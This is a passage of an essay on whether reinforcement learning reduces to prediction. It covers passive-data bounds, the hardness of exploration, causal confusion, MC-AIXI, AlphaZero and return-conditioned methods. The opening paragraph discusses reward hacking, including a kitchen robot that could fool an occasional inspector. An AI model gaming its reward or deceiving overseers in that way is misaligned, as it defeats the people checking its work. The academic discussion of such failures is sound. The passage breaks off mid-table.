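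*Agent-centric learning* (2025) raises the problem of reward hacking, as when a vacuum cleaner dumps dirt to collect it again. Silver and colleagues' kitchen robot could also hack its reward, because they suggest that a person could judge the kitchen's cleanliness by occasional inspection. But to fool the inspector, the robot would need perception, planning and some understanding of people. Reward hacking therefore gives little reason to doubt that reward can produce intelligence, though it is a serious reason not to trust reward to produce the behaviour we want.

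Other critics attack the explanation. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, denies that reward maximization can explain perception, language, generalization and the other abilities on the list, and compares the hypothesis to radical behaviourism. Silver and colleagues had anticipated a comparison with behaviourism, and argue that RL differs because an RL agent can build and use an internal state. Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), accuses them of confirmation bias. He says they report supporting evidence without considering other explanations, and overlook the assumptions that designers build into their systems. His criticism seems fair when applied to their examples. Their story about why a squirrel needs memory shows that memory is useful, but a defender of induction would say the same.

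*Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) supports the hypothesis but holds that, besides reward, a human-like agent needs a minimal set of components, which designers can build in or the agent can learn.

Alexander replies that the list omits the ability to design RL agents. If people can design good ones, a general AI should be able to as well, so he sketches an environment that would reward an agent for doing so. In this environment, the agent must write a "child" agent in a set number of keystrokes, along with a proof that the child is an agent. The parent's reward then depends on a measure of the child's quality. Fixing the number of keystrokes keeps the parent from collecting quick rewards by writing many trivial children.

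It is difficult to measure how powerful an agent is. The Legg–Hutter score is the best-known candidate, but nobody can compute it, and Silver and colleagues do not explain how to tell whether an agent is "sufficiently powerful". Alexander leaves open whether RL can learn to design RL agents.

One could object that the special environment is unnecessary, since a pebble collector might design other agents to help it. Alexander responds that we could not be sure it would, because a clever enough agent might find a way to avoid designing them. But this reasoning applies more widely than he intends, since a clever enough pebble collector might also find a way to do without language. It is therefore hard to be sure that an environment demands any particular ability.

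In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), Sutton discussed the paper with the researcher Stephen Hanson to clarify its position. He has since argued against relying on language models.

### What reduction in both directions settles

Showing that one problem is a special case of another does little to show which is fundamental. Hutter claims in his article that all induction problems can be framed as sequence prediction, nearly every AI problem as a game, and every task requiring intelligence as maximizing expected utility. All three claims could be true, even though at most one of these forms can be the basic problem.

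Arithmetic has a simpler example. Squaring is a special case of multiplication, yet a calculator that can only square, add, subtract and halve can still multiply, because

ab = ((a + b)² − a² − b²) / 2.

For 7 and 5, this gives (144 − 49 − 25)/2 = 35. Each operation can be computed from the other with little extra arithmetic, so it would be pointless to argue about which is fundamental.

Accurate prediction can itself be the reward. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) considers a defence of reward that uses the free-energy principle, a theory from neuroscience, to define internal reward as minimizing surprise. It objects that nobody can test or directly measure such internal rewards. Silver and colleagues object instead that minimizing surprise does not give an intelligence that people can direct towards many different goals.

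The extra work each reduction requires can separate prediction from RL. A problem that reduces to another with little extra work is not much harder than the other. If Hutter is right about learning from examples, a good universal RL agent can learn to predict with little extra effort. The known reductions of RL to prediction require more. AIQI needs exploration as well as a predictor, and its guarantee sets no limit on how long learning takes. On present evidence, general RL is therefore probably at least as hard as prediction and may be much harder.

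That supports the agent-first view on difficulty, but where researchers should work depends on how much of the effort of building an agent goes into its predictor.

Hutter's calculations for a version of AIXI with limited computing time show how much computation choosing an action can take. When the task is only to predict the next bit, picking the best guess takes at most about twice as long as computing a probability. For an agent with two possible actions and two possible responses at each step, a complete search 20 steps ahead covers 4²⁰ futures, or about a trillion. Better planning methods can avoid much of that search, but a more accurate predictor alone does not shorten it.

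## What does a learner lose if it cannot choose its own data?

Suppose a learner must make ten correct moves in a row to open a lock, choosing left or right at each step. A wrong move ends the episode, and the only reward comes when the lock opens. A learner that moves at random opens the lock once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 episodes on average. A learner that chooses its own moves and remembers where it failed needs at most 11 episodes, because each failure reveals the correct move at one more step.

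Now suppose another learner gets only the random player's records. If it knows the rules, it can work out the combination from any episode that reaches the last step, even one that fails there. Such an episode contains the right moves for all the earlier steps, and the result of either final move shows which one is right. But only one random episode in 512 gets that far.

| Steps in the lock | Random episodes per success | Random episodes a passive learner needs, on average | Most episodes an active learner needs |
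|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 16 | 6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 512 | 11 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 524,288 | 21 |

Better prediction does not close this gap. On the random player's records for the ten-step lock, always predicting "no reward" gives a mean squared error below 0.001. That is excellent by the usual standard of supervised learning, but the prediction does not help a learner open the lock.

### Records from a fixed policy

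Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a passive learner can face this problem whatever method it uses. In their setting, the environment has S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. Someone picks a logging policy, which is the policy that will collect the data, before learning anything about the environment. The learner then studies the records and must find a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best. In the worst case, the number of episodes it needs grows at least in proportion to

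A^min(S − 1, H) / ε²

The ten-step lock has two actions and 11 states, including one for a failed episode, so the first part of the formula gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The bound applies to any method of learning from the records, so switching to Solomonoff's operator induction would not improve the bound.

The bound also assumes the best possible logging policy, which is to act uniformly at random. Any other policy does worse on some environment. For example, if the logger moves left nine times in ten and the lock needs ten moves to the right, it succeeds on average once in ten billion episodes.

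Xiao and colleagues show that collecting data with a policy that is already good does not help in general. Suppose that ignoring the lock earns a reward of 0.9 and opening it earns 1. A policy that always ignores the lock is close to optimal, but its records contain nothing about the combination, however long it runs.

Passive data are much less of a handicap in some other cases. The exponent is the smaller of S − 1 and H, so the amount of data needed stays manageable if either the number of states or the length of an episode is small. With a single decision per episode, random records are about as useful as chosen ones. The amount needed also becomes polynomial if someone can place the learner in any state and try any action there, as a simulator sometimes allows. In the lock, trying one move at each of the ten steps would then reveal the whole combination, even if the learner had fixed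 its list of trials in advance. The passive learner lacks a way to reach the distant states, which an active learner reaches by adapting its actions to what it has already seen.

Many experiments with learning from fixed records have nevertheless gone well. Xiao and colleagues found that the promising benchmark results almost always used data from a noisy version of a near-optimal policy. Such data makes learning much easier. An expert who knows the combination and makes the wrong move 5 percent of the time still opens the lock in about 60 percent of episodes, so a passive learner would find the combination almost immediately. Records are therefore a good substitute for exploration only if somebody has already learned how to handle the environment.

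### Exploration can be harder than prediction

In small environments, a learner that can act can get the data it needs. The learner might still have too much to compute, but a defender of induction could hope that a good predictor would handle the hard part of the computation.

*Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2024) tests this hope on block Markov decision processes. In these environments, a few hidden states determine everything that matters, but the learner sees only complicated observations. Suppose the lock shows a photograph at each step instead of the step number. Photographs of the same step vary, but each photograph belongs to only one step. The learner doesn't know the function that maps photographs to steps, but it has a class of candidates Φ that contains this function.

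The number of episodes a learner needs is polynomial in the number of hidden states and the logarithm of the size of Φ, and does not depend on how many photographs are possible. But without further assumptions about Φ, computing time grows with the size of Φ itself, which is exponential in n for a class of neural networks with n neurons.

To find out how much of this difficulty comes from prediction, Golowich and colleagues give the learner a regression oracle, a subroutine that handles prediction for it. The oracle receives independent examples of observations, each labeled 0 or 1, where the chance of a 1 depends only on the hidden state. It returns a function that estimates this chance with a small mean squared error. Earlier work had shown that RL in these environments is at least as hard as regression but had left open whether it is harder.

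For exploration without a reward, they prove that it can be. The task is to find a set of policies that between them reach every hidden state about as often as any policy could. The proof depends on learning parities with noise, a standard hard problem in cryptography:

1. Someone picks a secret string of n bits.
2. Each example consists of a random string and one extra bit. The extra bit is 1 if the random string and the secret share an odd number of 1s. With the secret 101, the string 110 gives 1, because they share a 1 only in the first place.
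3. Noise makes the extra bit wrong with probability 1/2 − δ, so a tiny δ leaves it close to a coin toss.

Without noise, a learner can use simple algebra to recover the secret from about n examples. Golowich and colleagues assume that with heavy noise, the time needed to recover it grows faster than any fixed power of 1/δ.

The simplest construction has two hidden states, 0 and 1, and two observations per episode. Each observation contains an encrypted copy of the state and a noisy parity example whose extra bit flips if the state is 1. In regression, the learner can use a label that is informative about the state to undo the flip, which leaves an ordinary parity problem. An explorer has no labels, so it can only compare the two observations from the same episode. This cancels the effect of the state but combines the noise from both observations.

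Suppose that δ is 0.01 and that labels match the hidden state three times in four. The regression learner's bits are then wrong 49.5 percent of the time, and the explorer's are wrong 49.98 percent of the time. The explorer's advantage over a coin toss is 25 times smaller, which, under the assumption, makes the secret much harder to find. The full proof uses longer episodes because with only two steps, a random player already visits both states often enough for most purposes.

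The theorem shows that for any fixed exponent C, there is a family of these environments in which exploration takes longer than regression by a factor of at least (H · A · S · log |Φ|)^C. So no reduction can work everywhere with only modest overhead. The theorem does not establish an exponential gap, and it holds only for regression problems that could arise in those environments.

### A good predictor with nothing to ask

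The second main result of Golowich and colleagues is a stronger bound for RL with a reward. They assume that there are certain scrambling functions that no fast program can tell from random shuffles. Under this assumption, there is a family of block processes in which any RL algorithm with a regression oracle must either take exponential time or need exponentially accurate answers from the oracle. The task is hard even though the best policies in these environments have short descriptions.

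The oracle would solve any suitable regression problem, but the learner cannot construct a useful one. It needs labels that carry information about the hidden states. Normally it could get them by trying two different actions and asking which observations came from which action. In this family, however, all fixed sequences of actions lead to the same distribution of hidden states at each step, so the comparison gives no information about those states.

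These are artificial environments, and the proofs depend on unproven, if plausible, assumptions. Golowich and colleagues also list three cases in which the reduction to regression does work:

- **The data already cover everything.** If the records include the situations that any policy might meet, the learner can find a good policy by repeated regression on action values.
- **Each episode has one decision.** Random actions then explore well enough, and the RL problem is computationally equivalent to regression.
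- **Actions have certain effects.** If the same action in the same hidden state always leads to the same next state, the learner can explore with fixed sequences of actions. It can use regression to discard the sequences that lead nowhere new.

The ten-step lock is an example of the last case, even in the version with photographs. A passive learner does very badly on it, but an active learner with a good regression routine can handle it. So a learner can lose a great deal by being passive even where exploration is computationally easy. The results about data and the results about computing time are separate objections to the claim that RL reduces to prediction.

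### Which predictions are enough?

A different kind of prediction can supply the missing labels. Rohatgi and Foster (2025), in *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, study two-context regression, which predicts a label from two observations at once. Their algorithm uses it to explore a block process one step at a time:

1. It collects pairs of consecutive observations in which the learner took a particular action, and mixes them with pairs whose second observation comes from a different episode.
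2. It trains the predictor to tell the real pairs from the mixed ones.
3. It groups together observations that the predictor treats alike, since these probably come from the same hidden state.
4. It invents a reward for reaching each group, finds a policy that earns it, and uses those policies to collect data about the next step.

Rohatgi and Foster prove that this method explores efficiently whenever two-context regression is efficient. They also prove that, under a mild condition, any efficient exploration method can be turned into an efficient method for two-context regression. Under that condition, exploration and two-context regression are therefore equally hard in these environments, up to polynomial factors.

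This supports the induction-first view, probably more than any result that uses ordinary regression. A predictor can do the hard computation in exploration if it is given the right prediction problems. But the algorithm has to construct those problems, along with the rewards, and then collect the data. The polynomial factors are also enormous. The error allowed in the predictor shrinks with the 32nd power of the number of actions, which for just two actions is a factor of more than four billion.

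Ordinary regression becomes sufficient again if the learner can return to any observation it has seen, as a player can with saved games. This is no longer true in low-rank processes, a wider class in which the probability of a transition is a sum of d products. Each product has one factor that depends on the current state and action and another that depends on the next state. Rohatgi and Foster construct examples of these processes in which regression is easy but exploration is hard even with the ability to return, again under a cryptographic assumption.

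A more recent algorithm, from *Breaking the Computational Barrier* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), seems at first to contradict this because it explores low-rank processes using only supervised learning as a subroutine. In each round it fits a model of the environment, adds a bonus to the reward for actions whose effects are still uncertain, and works backwards from the last step to find a policy. For ten-step episodes, a round takes one model fit, up to 45 regressions and nine new episodes in the real environment.

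The results are compatible because the newer paper uses "supervised learning" more broadly. Huang and colleagues fit a complete model of how states follow one another, whereas the negative result concerns regression on a single number. They also assume that the learner knows the reward function, can simulate its fitted model, and can sample from a distribution that covers the states the best policy would visit in that model. Under these assumptions, supervised learning can do the rest of the computing, but the exploration bonus is still a separate part of the design.

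None of these theorems guarantees that the prediction subroutine will run quickly. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that for linear models the subroutine takes little compute and is well understood, while for neural networks it is gradient descent, which often works in practice but has no worst-case guarantee.

### The price of finding out

*The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (Foster, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) gives a general theory of how many interactions a learner needs. It shows how to turn any method for estimating a model into a method for making decisions, and it measures how much performance is lost in the conversion.

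In each round the learner has an estimated model M̄ of its environment and picks a decision π, which may be one action or a policy for a whole episode. It picks at random, with probabilities p. The decision-estimation coefficient is

dec(γ) = min over p, max over M, of the average of [ R(M, π) − γ · D²(M(π), M̄(π)) ]

Here M is any model that might be true, and R(M, π) is the regret, the reward lost by choosing π instead of the best decision under M. D² is the squared Hellinger distance, which measures how differently the two models predict the outcome of π. The number γ sets how much reward the learner will give up to gain information.

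A small coefficient means that the learner can always choose in such a way that costly mistakes show up in the data. If the estimated model is wrong and the decision turns out badly, the outcome will probably look different from what the model predicted, and the estimate will improve. It follows from the definition that over T rounds

total regret ≤ T · dec(γ) + γ · (total estimation error)

With A unrelated options, the coefficient is proportional to A/γ. For the best γ, the total regret over T rounds is proportional to √(A · T · E), where E is the total estimation error. If E stays bounded, the regret per round shrinks towards zero as T grows.

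Foster and colleagues also prove a lower bound, in terms of the same coefficient, that holds for every algorithm. A better predictor can reduce the estimation error, but it does not make informative data easier to obtain.

How much the learner loses depends heavily on the feedback it gets. Suppose the ten-step lock reports only whether a complete sequence of ten moves worked. There are 1,024 possible sequences, so an active learner that never repeats one needs 512.5 attempts on average, compared with 1,024 for random guessing. Choosing its own data hardly helps this learner. If it also learned where each attempt failed, it would need at most 11 attempts.

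In some cases covered by the theory, learning to act is infeasible even though the thing to predict has a simple form. Suppose the best possible action values are a weighted sum of d known features. In ordinary noiseless regression, roughly d examples are enough to find the d weights. For RL, the coefficient gives a lower bound of order 2^d, which is about a billion for 30 features. If actions have deterministic effects, the bound falls to d.

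Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, describe the approach as splitting decisions into two parts: estimation, which any supervised method can handle, and an exploration rule. For problems with one decision per round, the rule can be very short. An algorithm called SquareCB gives every option except the apparent best a probability of

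1 / (A + γ · gap)

where the gap is how far its predicted reward falls below the best one. The apparent best gets whatever probability is left. With three options, predicted rewards of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, and γ = 20, the probabilities are about 72, 20 and 8 percent. Companies including Uber and Expedia have used this rule or close relatives of it.

Foster and Rakhlin consider the theory essentially complete for such short problems. They call it a frontier for long sequences of decisions, where they say it remains unclear how much deliberate exploration matters in practice. So Özkural's picture of a strong predictor with a simple addition is nearly right for choosing which advertisement to show, but nobody has yet found an exploration rule for long tasks that is both simple and reliably efficient.

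### Watching an action and taking it

Besides leaving things out, passive data can mislead a learner about actions that appear in them thousands of times.

Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a mild form of an illness and half have a severe form. A drug raises the chance of recovery from 70 to 90 percent in mild cases and from 20 to 40 percent in severe ones. The doctors can tell the cases apart and give the drug to 90 percent of the severe patients but only 10 percent of the mild ones. Their records list the treatment and outcome but not severity.

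| | Recovery with the drug | Recovery without it |
|---|---|---|
| In the doctors' records | 45% | 65% |
| If every patient gets the same treatment | 65% | 45% |

A perfect predictor trained on these records would predict that a treated patient has a 45 percent chance of recovery, and it would be right about patients whom the doctors treat. But a learner that used this prediction to choose treatments would withhold a drug that helps everyone, and more records of the same kind would only make it more confident. Receiving the drug is a sign of severe illness in the records, but not when the learner assigns it by its own rule, which is why medical researchers assign treatments at random.

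A predictor can make the same mistake about its own behaviour. *Shaking the Foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses this problem in models that learn to predict whole sequences of actions and observations and then generate actions themselves.

For example, suppose a patient has illness A or illness B, with equal probability. An expert knows which from a test whose result is missing from the records, and gives the matching drug on 99 percent of days. The right drug brings a good day 80 percent of the time, and the wrong one 20 percent of the time. A model trained on the expert's records then treats a new patient without seeing the test result. On the first day it has no information, so it picks drug A by chance, and the patient has a bad day.

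If the model treats its own choice of drug A as though the expert had made it, the choice is strong evidence for illness A. After one bad day, the weights are 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.198 for A and 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 for B, so the model gives A a probability of 96 percent and will probably choose drug A again. If the patient then has another bad day, the probability of A rises to 99.8 percent, although the drug is failing. A model that learned only from the results would give B a probability of 80 percent after one bad day and 94 percent after two.

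The remedy in *Shaking the Foundations* is to treat the model's own actions as interventions. The model may learn from what follows an action, but not from the fact that it took the action. AIXI and Self-AIXI both work this way, since neither counts its own choices as evidence about the environment.

Özkural's reduction also avoids this error when the learner trains on its own history. Each of his questions includes everything the learner had observed before it acted, so its past choices cannot reflect knowledge that is missing from the record. The error can occur when the training data come from someone who knew more than the record shows.

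### Can records teach a learner to experiment?

Passive training, in which the learner chooses none of its data, can still produce a competent experimenter. For example, a model could be trained on records of people opening thousands of different locks, each by trying a move, remembering the failures and starting again. To predict their moves, the model would have to learn this procedure, since no single combination fits all the locks. If it were then allowed to try a new lock, it could open it in at most 11 episodes.

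In *Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained agents only to imitate an expert that first experimented and then used what it had found. When the agents could act for themselves in new situations, they also experimented, and they discovered and used causal relations that had never appeared in their training data.

This does not conflict with Xiao and colleagues' bound, which applies to a learner that must find a good policy for an unfamiliar environment using only records of that environment. The imitating agent learns a general method from records, then collects its own data about the new case. It also avoids the hospital's problem if the record shows what the expert knew, because the expert's actions then carry no hidden information.

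The result supports the case for induction, since a predictor can learn to explore well. But the records it learns from must show people or programs experimenting, so somebody must have explored actively earlier. A model trained only on records of experts who already knew each combination would learn that locks open on the first attempt.

### Is each decision a separate problem?

We can also use the lock to test Özkural's reply that each decision is a separate induction problem. Suppose that in each of 100 episodes, the learner can now either leave the lock alone and earn 0.1, or try it and earn 1 if it opens.

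Suppose the learner judges each decision separately. Without knowing the combination, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of opening the lock, so an attempt earns about 0.001 on average, far less than the 0.1 it earns by leaving the lock alone. It therefore leaves the lock alone, learns nothing about it, and faces the same decision again. After 100 decisions, each correct on its own, it has earned 10. A learner that keeps trying fails at most ten times and earns at least 90.

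No prediction was wrong along the way. The separate treatment leaves out how each decision affects what the learner will know when it makes the next. Özkural could extend the question to the total reward from all 100 episodes, but the answer would again depend on the missing later actions. After a first attempt, the total averages about 95 if the learner keeps trying and 9.9 if it gives up after one failure. Random actions like AIQI's would eventually end the deadlock, but on a long lock this can take as long as it does with random data.

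A more promising defence would be for the predictor to also estimate how much it would learn from each action, and for the learner to give that estimate some weight. This design is sensible, and Foster and colleagues' rule similarly trades off reward against information. But it no longer treats decisions as separate, because information has value only for later decisions.

The reply works where a decision has no effect on later data, as with the bus passenger logging phone reception or a trader too small to move the prices on a public screen. It also helps in a changing environment, because a learner that solves a new induction problem at every step can respond to any change that appears in its observations. The learner would notice at once if the reward for leaving the lock alone fell from 0.1 to 0.05, but it would not find out if the reward for opening the lock rose from 1 to 50, so it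 would keep leaving the lock alone for 0.05.

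## Is choosing an action just one more prediction?

A learner that leaves the lock alone and one that keeps trying it may make all the same predictions and still receive very different rewards, because they choose different actions. Özkural nevertheless argues that an agent's intelligence must come from inductive inference, not from choosing actions, because taking a maximum or adding up rewards surely cannot supply it.

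He is right about cases where the predictor supplies each action's total return, as Proposition 1 assumes. If the predicted totals for four available actions are 3, 7, 2 and 5, finding the best action takes three comparisons, and nobody would call that intelligence.

In other problems, a learner knows the rules of its world but not the returns. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three matches from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last match wins. Anyone who has read these rules can predict exactly what pile each move will leave, so they have nothing more to learn about the rules by induction. They still have to work out how many matches to take first.

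One way to find out is to follow all 223,317 possible courses of the game. Working backwards is much quicker, because it examines only 21 piles. A player who faces one, two or three matches wins at once. A player who faces four loses, because every move leaves the opponent between one and three. A player who faces five, six or seven can leave four and win. Continuing like this shows that every multiple of four is a losing pile, so the first player should take one match and leave 20. Both methods start from the same knowledge and differ only in the planning.

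A defender of induction could treat choosing a move as predicting the answer to "Which move wins?" But to answer correctly, a predictor must either do the backward calculation itself or have learned from the results of someone else's. A predictor that does the calculation is still planning, but one that learns from enough solved piles could discover the rule about multiples of four and never need to plan again. Nobody knows such a simple rule for chess or Go, and programs for those games combine planning with learned shortcuts.

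### What looking ahead costs

AIXI does all its planning by brute force. According to *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), it searches a tree of possible futures that extends to the end of its life. If the agent has A actions, can receive X different percepts (combinations of observation and reward) and looks m steps ahead, the time for the complete calculation grows in proportion to

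(A · X)^m

With 4 possible actions and 8 possible percepts at each step, there are 32¹⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possible futures over 10 steps. A computer checking a million per second would need about 36 years to make one decision. Looking one step further would take more than 1,100 years.

Good prediction can help a planner that skips impossible futures. If the predictor could rule out all but one percept after each action, only 4¹⁰ futures, or about a million, would remain. But the number of action sequences would still multiply at every step, and in an uncertain world many percepts would remain possible too.

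### Monte Carlo AIXI

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, built the first version of AIXI that a computer can run. They divide the formula into learning, which is the mixture of programs, and planning, which is the alternation of maxima and sums, and approximate each part separately. For learning they use context tree weighting, the same fast predictor that Kim and Lee later used to test AIQI. For planning they use Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures instead of listing them all. Each simulation has four stages:

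1. It starts from the present and follows a tree of futures that earlier simulations have built. The planner picks the actions, and the predictor supplies the percepts.
2. When it reaches the edge of the tree, it adds a new branch.
3. From there it takes random actions until it reaches the planning horizon.
4. It adds up the rewards and updates the average return of every branch it passed through.

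Within the tree, the planner picks the action with the highest value of

average return + C · √( log T / Tₐ )

Here the average return is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, T is the number of simulations that have reached this point, Tₐ is the number that took action a there, and C controls how much the planner explores. Suppose 100 simulations have reached a point, and C is 1. Eighty took action A, with an average return of 0.6, and twenty took action B, with an average of 0.5. A scores 0.6 + 0.24 = 0.84 and B scores 0.5 + 0.48 = 0.98, so the next simulation takes B. The planner tries promising actions most often but keeps checking the others. With enough simulations, its estimates approach those of the complete search.

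Veness and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to testing Özkural's claim directly. They kept the predictor but replaced the tree search with a simpler procedure that makes predictions and then picks the maximum. For each available action, it averages the returns of many simulated futures in which every later action is random, and then it takes the action with the highest average. Both versions had the same experience and used the same number of simulations per decision.

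| Game | Average reward with the simpler procedure | Average reward with tree search |
|---|---|---|
| Extended Tiger | −0.97 | 3.97 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Cheese maze | 1.25 | 1.28 |
| Noughts and crosses | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Tiger | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| One-dimensional maze | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The rules of Extended Tiger explain the large difference there. One of two doors hides a tiger and the other hides gold. Opening the gold door gives a reward of 30, and opening the tiger door gives a penalty of 100. The agent starts on a chair. It can listen for the tiger, which carries a penalty of 1 and reveals the tiger's position correctly 85 percent of the time. It can listen only while sitting, and it has to stand up before it can open a door.

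Suppose the agent has heard the tiger on the left twice and is 97 percent sure it is there. If the agent stands up and opens the right door, it earns about 26 on average. But the simpler procedure calculates the value of standing up as if the agent's later actions were random. The agent would then be equally likely to open either door, for an average of −35, so standing up looks like a very bad choice. The procedure's score of −0.97 is close to the −1 per step that an agent would earn by sitting and listening forever, so the agent probably did that.

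The predictor was the same in both versions, so it cannot explain the difference. But the other seven games support Özkural, since tree search added little or nothing in them. Veness and colleagues suggest that their tests were modest and that planning several steps ahead mattered less in them than having an accurate model. They also tried a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁶⁰ states, in which the player sees only its immediate surroundings. They remark that planning in this game would be difficult even for an agent that knew the true environment.

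In a preliminary experiment, Veness and colleagues used the tree search's choices of action to train a second predictor to guess those choices. They then replaced the random actions in the search's third stage with the predictor's guesses. This clearly improved the planner's play in the cheese maze, and they report similar behaviour in the other games they tried.

### AlphaZero

DeepMind's programs for board games depend on the same cycle. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which started with the rules of Go and no examples of human play. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A tree search then runs 1,600 simulations, favouring moves that have a high probability from the network, that have led to good positions and that have not yet been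 tried often. The search usually finds much stronger moves than the network alone.

The network then learns to predict what the search found. Suppose it gives two moves probabilities of 70 and 30 percent, but 400 of the simulations choose the first move and 1,200 choose the second. The network's new targets are 25 and 75 percent. For each position, training reduces

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a)

plus a small penalty that keeps the network's weights from growing too large. Here v is the predicted result and z the actual one, while p(a) is the network's probability for move a and π(a) is the share that the search gave it. Both terms measure errors of prediction, so everything the network learns, it learns by supervised learning. But the search produces the targets for the moves, and also plays the games that provide the results.

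Silver and colleagues tested how well the network plays without search by always taking the move with the highest probability. They rated the players on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75 percent of games. The network reached 3,055 alone and 5,185 with search. If the scale is reliable over so wide a gap, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search.

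These figures give Özkural some support. A predictor that simply picked its highest-scoring move was rated 3,055, almost as strong as the earlier program that beat the European champion in 2015, which was rated 3,144. But the predictor had learned its moves from a search, so its rating is partly a product of planning. The remaining 2,130 points came entirely from looking ahead during the game.

Silver and colleagues trained a second network, with the same design, to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted them more accurately than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught network played better, defeating it within the first 24 hours of training.

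AlphaZero applies almost the same method to several games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, then a world-champion program, and won 28, drew 72 and lost none. AlphaZero examined only 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million, but its network's learned predictions made up for the smaller search by directing it to the most promising lines.

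AlphaZero's training used 5,000 of Google's machine-learning chips to play the games and 64 newer ones to train the network. Most of the hardware went into producing data rather than learning from it, although the two kinds of chip are not directly comparable and much of the work of playing is running the network on new positions.

So a predictor can take over much of a planner's work, but something has to produce good decisions for it to learn from. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* presents Self-AIXI as the extreme case of this approach, in which models of the agent and its environment replace planning entirely. It adds that this arguably describes human planning too, since we make plans without knowing which strategy we will end up following. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) also describes Self-AIXI as replacing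 exhaustive search with learning, provided the agent still explores enough.

### One search for both jobs

Özkural accepts that basic sequence prediction does not readily solve optimization problems, but he argues that one algorithm, Levin's universal search, can handle both induction and optimization. This search, which Schmidhuber (2003) describes in *The New AI*, gives more likely programs more time and keeps doubling the time limit until one of them solves the problem. Only the check for a solution changes from problem to problem. For induction, the search checks whether a program reproduces the data, and for optimization, it checks whether a program's result beats the best one so far.

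Schmidhuber's OOPS, the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, adds a memory to this search so that later programs can reuse earlier solutions. He first trained it on a simple exercise in recursion, where a program calls itself, which it solved in about eight hours on an ordinary computer. Within a few more days, it found a program for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of disks must be moved one at a time without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The program works for any number of disks. With 30, the shortest solution takes more than a billion moves.

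OOPS-RL, the design Özkural cites, runs two such searches in turn, one for a world model and one for a control program. Each search gets a fixed amount of time before every action.

This shows that a single kind of search can serve both purposes, but it gives no reason to attribute the intelligence to induction rather than to search. Schmidhuber says that any reinforcement learner needs a searcher as a component. If the core of intelligence is whatever algorithm the two purposes share, search is a better candidate than induction.

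However, search alone is not enough, as Schmidhuber's own example shows. In the nth trial, an agent can open one of two boxes. The left one contains 100n Swiss francs and the right one 2ⁿ, but the agent doesn't know this. In each of the first nine trials the left box contains more, so a search for the policy that would have done best so far returns "open the left box". In the tenth trial the left box contains 1,000 francs and the right box 1,024. To choose correctly, the agent has to find the pattern in the amounts and extend it.

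Search and induction are different things, even if one algorithm can carry out both. Solomonoff's ideal predictor doesn't search, because it gives every program a weight. Search becomes necessary only when computing time is limited. A program that fits the old data may still predict new data badly, which is why Solomonoff favours simple programs. A planner with a correct model doesn't have this problem, because it can work out from the model whether a plan succeeds. Özkural's answer still keeps the two jobs in separate modules. Schmidhuber does not claim that dividing the time this way is always best.

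Hutter takes nearly the opposite position to Özkural. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* states that game playing and optimization cannot be reduced to induction systems. In *Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments*, Hutter writes, "Prediction means guessing the future, but not influencing it." AIQI suggests that the first statement is too strong if it means these problems cannot be restated as prediction at all, since a predictor of returns can replace the planner in the long run. But the distinction between predicting the future and influencing it still matters to anyone building the system, because AIQI must also act on its predictions and try actions at random.

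### Asking a predictor for success

Some methods are designed to avoid even taking the maximum. They train a predictor on records of past actions and their results, give it a good result as input, and then take the action it predicts. If this worked in general, choosing an action would be just one more prediction.

Sergey Levine's 2018 tutorial *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* sets out the theory behind one such approach, control as inference. At every step, we imagine an extra event called "success", which happens with probability e^r, where r is the reward and we have shifted all rewards so that none is above zero. The probability of success at every step is then e raised to the total reward. If the environment contains no chance, Bayes' theorem gives

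P(actions | success) ∝ P(actions) · e^(total reward)

We can find the better of two actions by conditioning on success, without ever comparing them. Suppose both are equally common in the records, and one always gives a reward of 0 while the other always gives −2. Once we assume success, the first has a probability of 88 percent and the second 12 percent. Multiplying both rewards by a number greater than 1 would bring the first closer to 100 percent.

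Upside-down RL, which Schmidhuber proposed in 2019, applies the idea more directly. It predicts an action from the desired return and the available time, whereas an ordinary value-based learner predicts the return from an action. The *Decision Transformer* of Chen and colleagues (2021) does something similar with a transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models. It learns from recorded sequences of states, actions and returns, and a user then gives it a high return as the target.

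Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, say these methods are simple and perform well on standard tests, such as simulated walking and Atari games. But those tests involve little or no chance. If a sequence of actions scored high once, repeating it will produce the same score, so a learner can safely copy its best records.

### When the best records were lucky

Suppose action G pays 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, while action S always pays 5. Someone has tried each action 500 times:

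| Action | Records with a return of 10 | Records with a return of 5 | Records with a return of 0 | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 50 | 0 | 450 | 1 |
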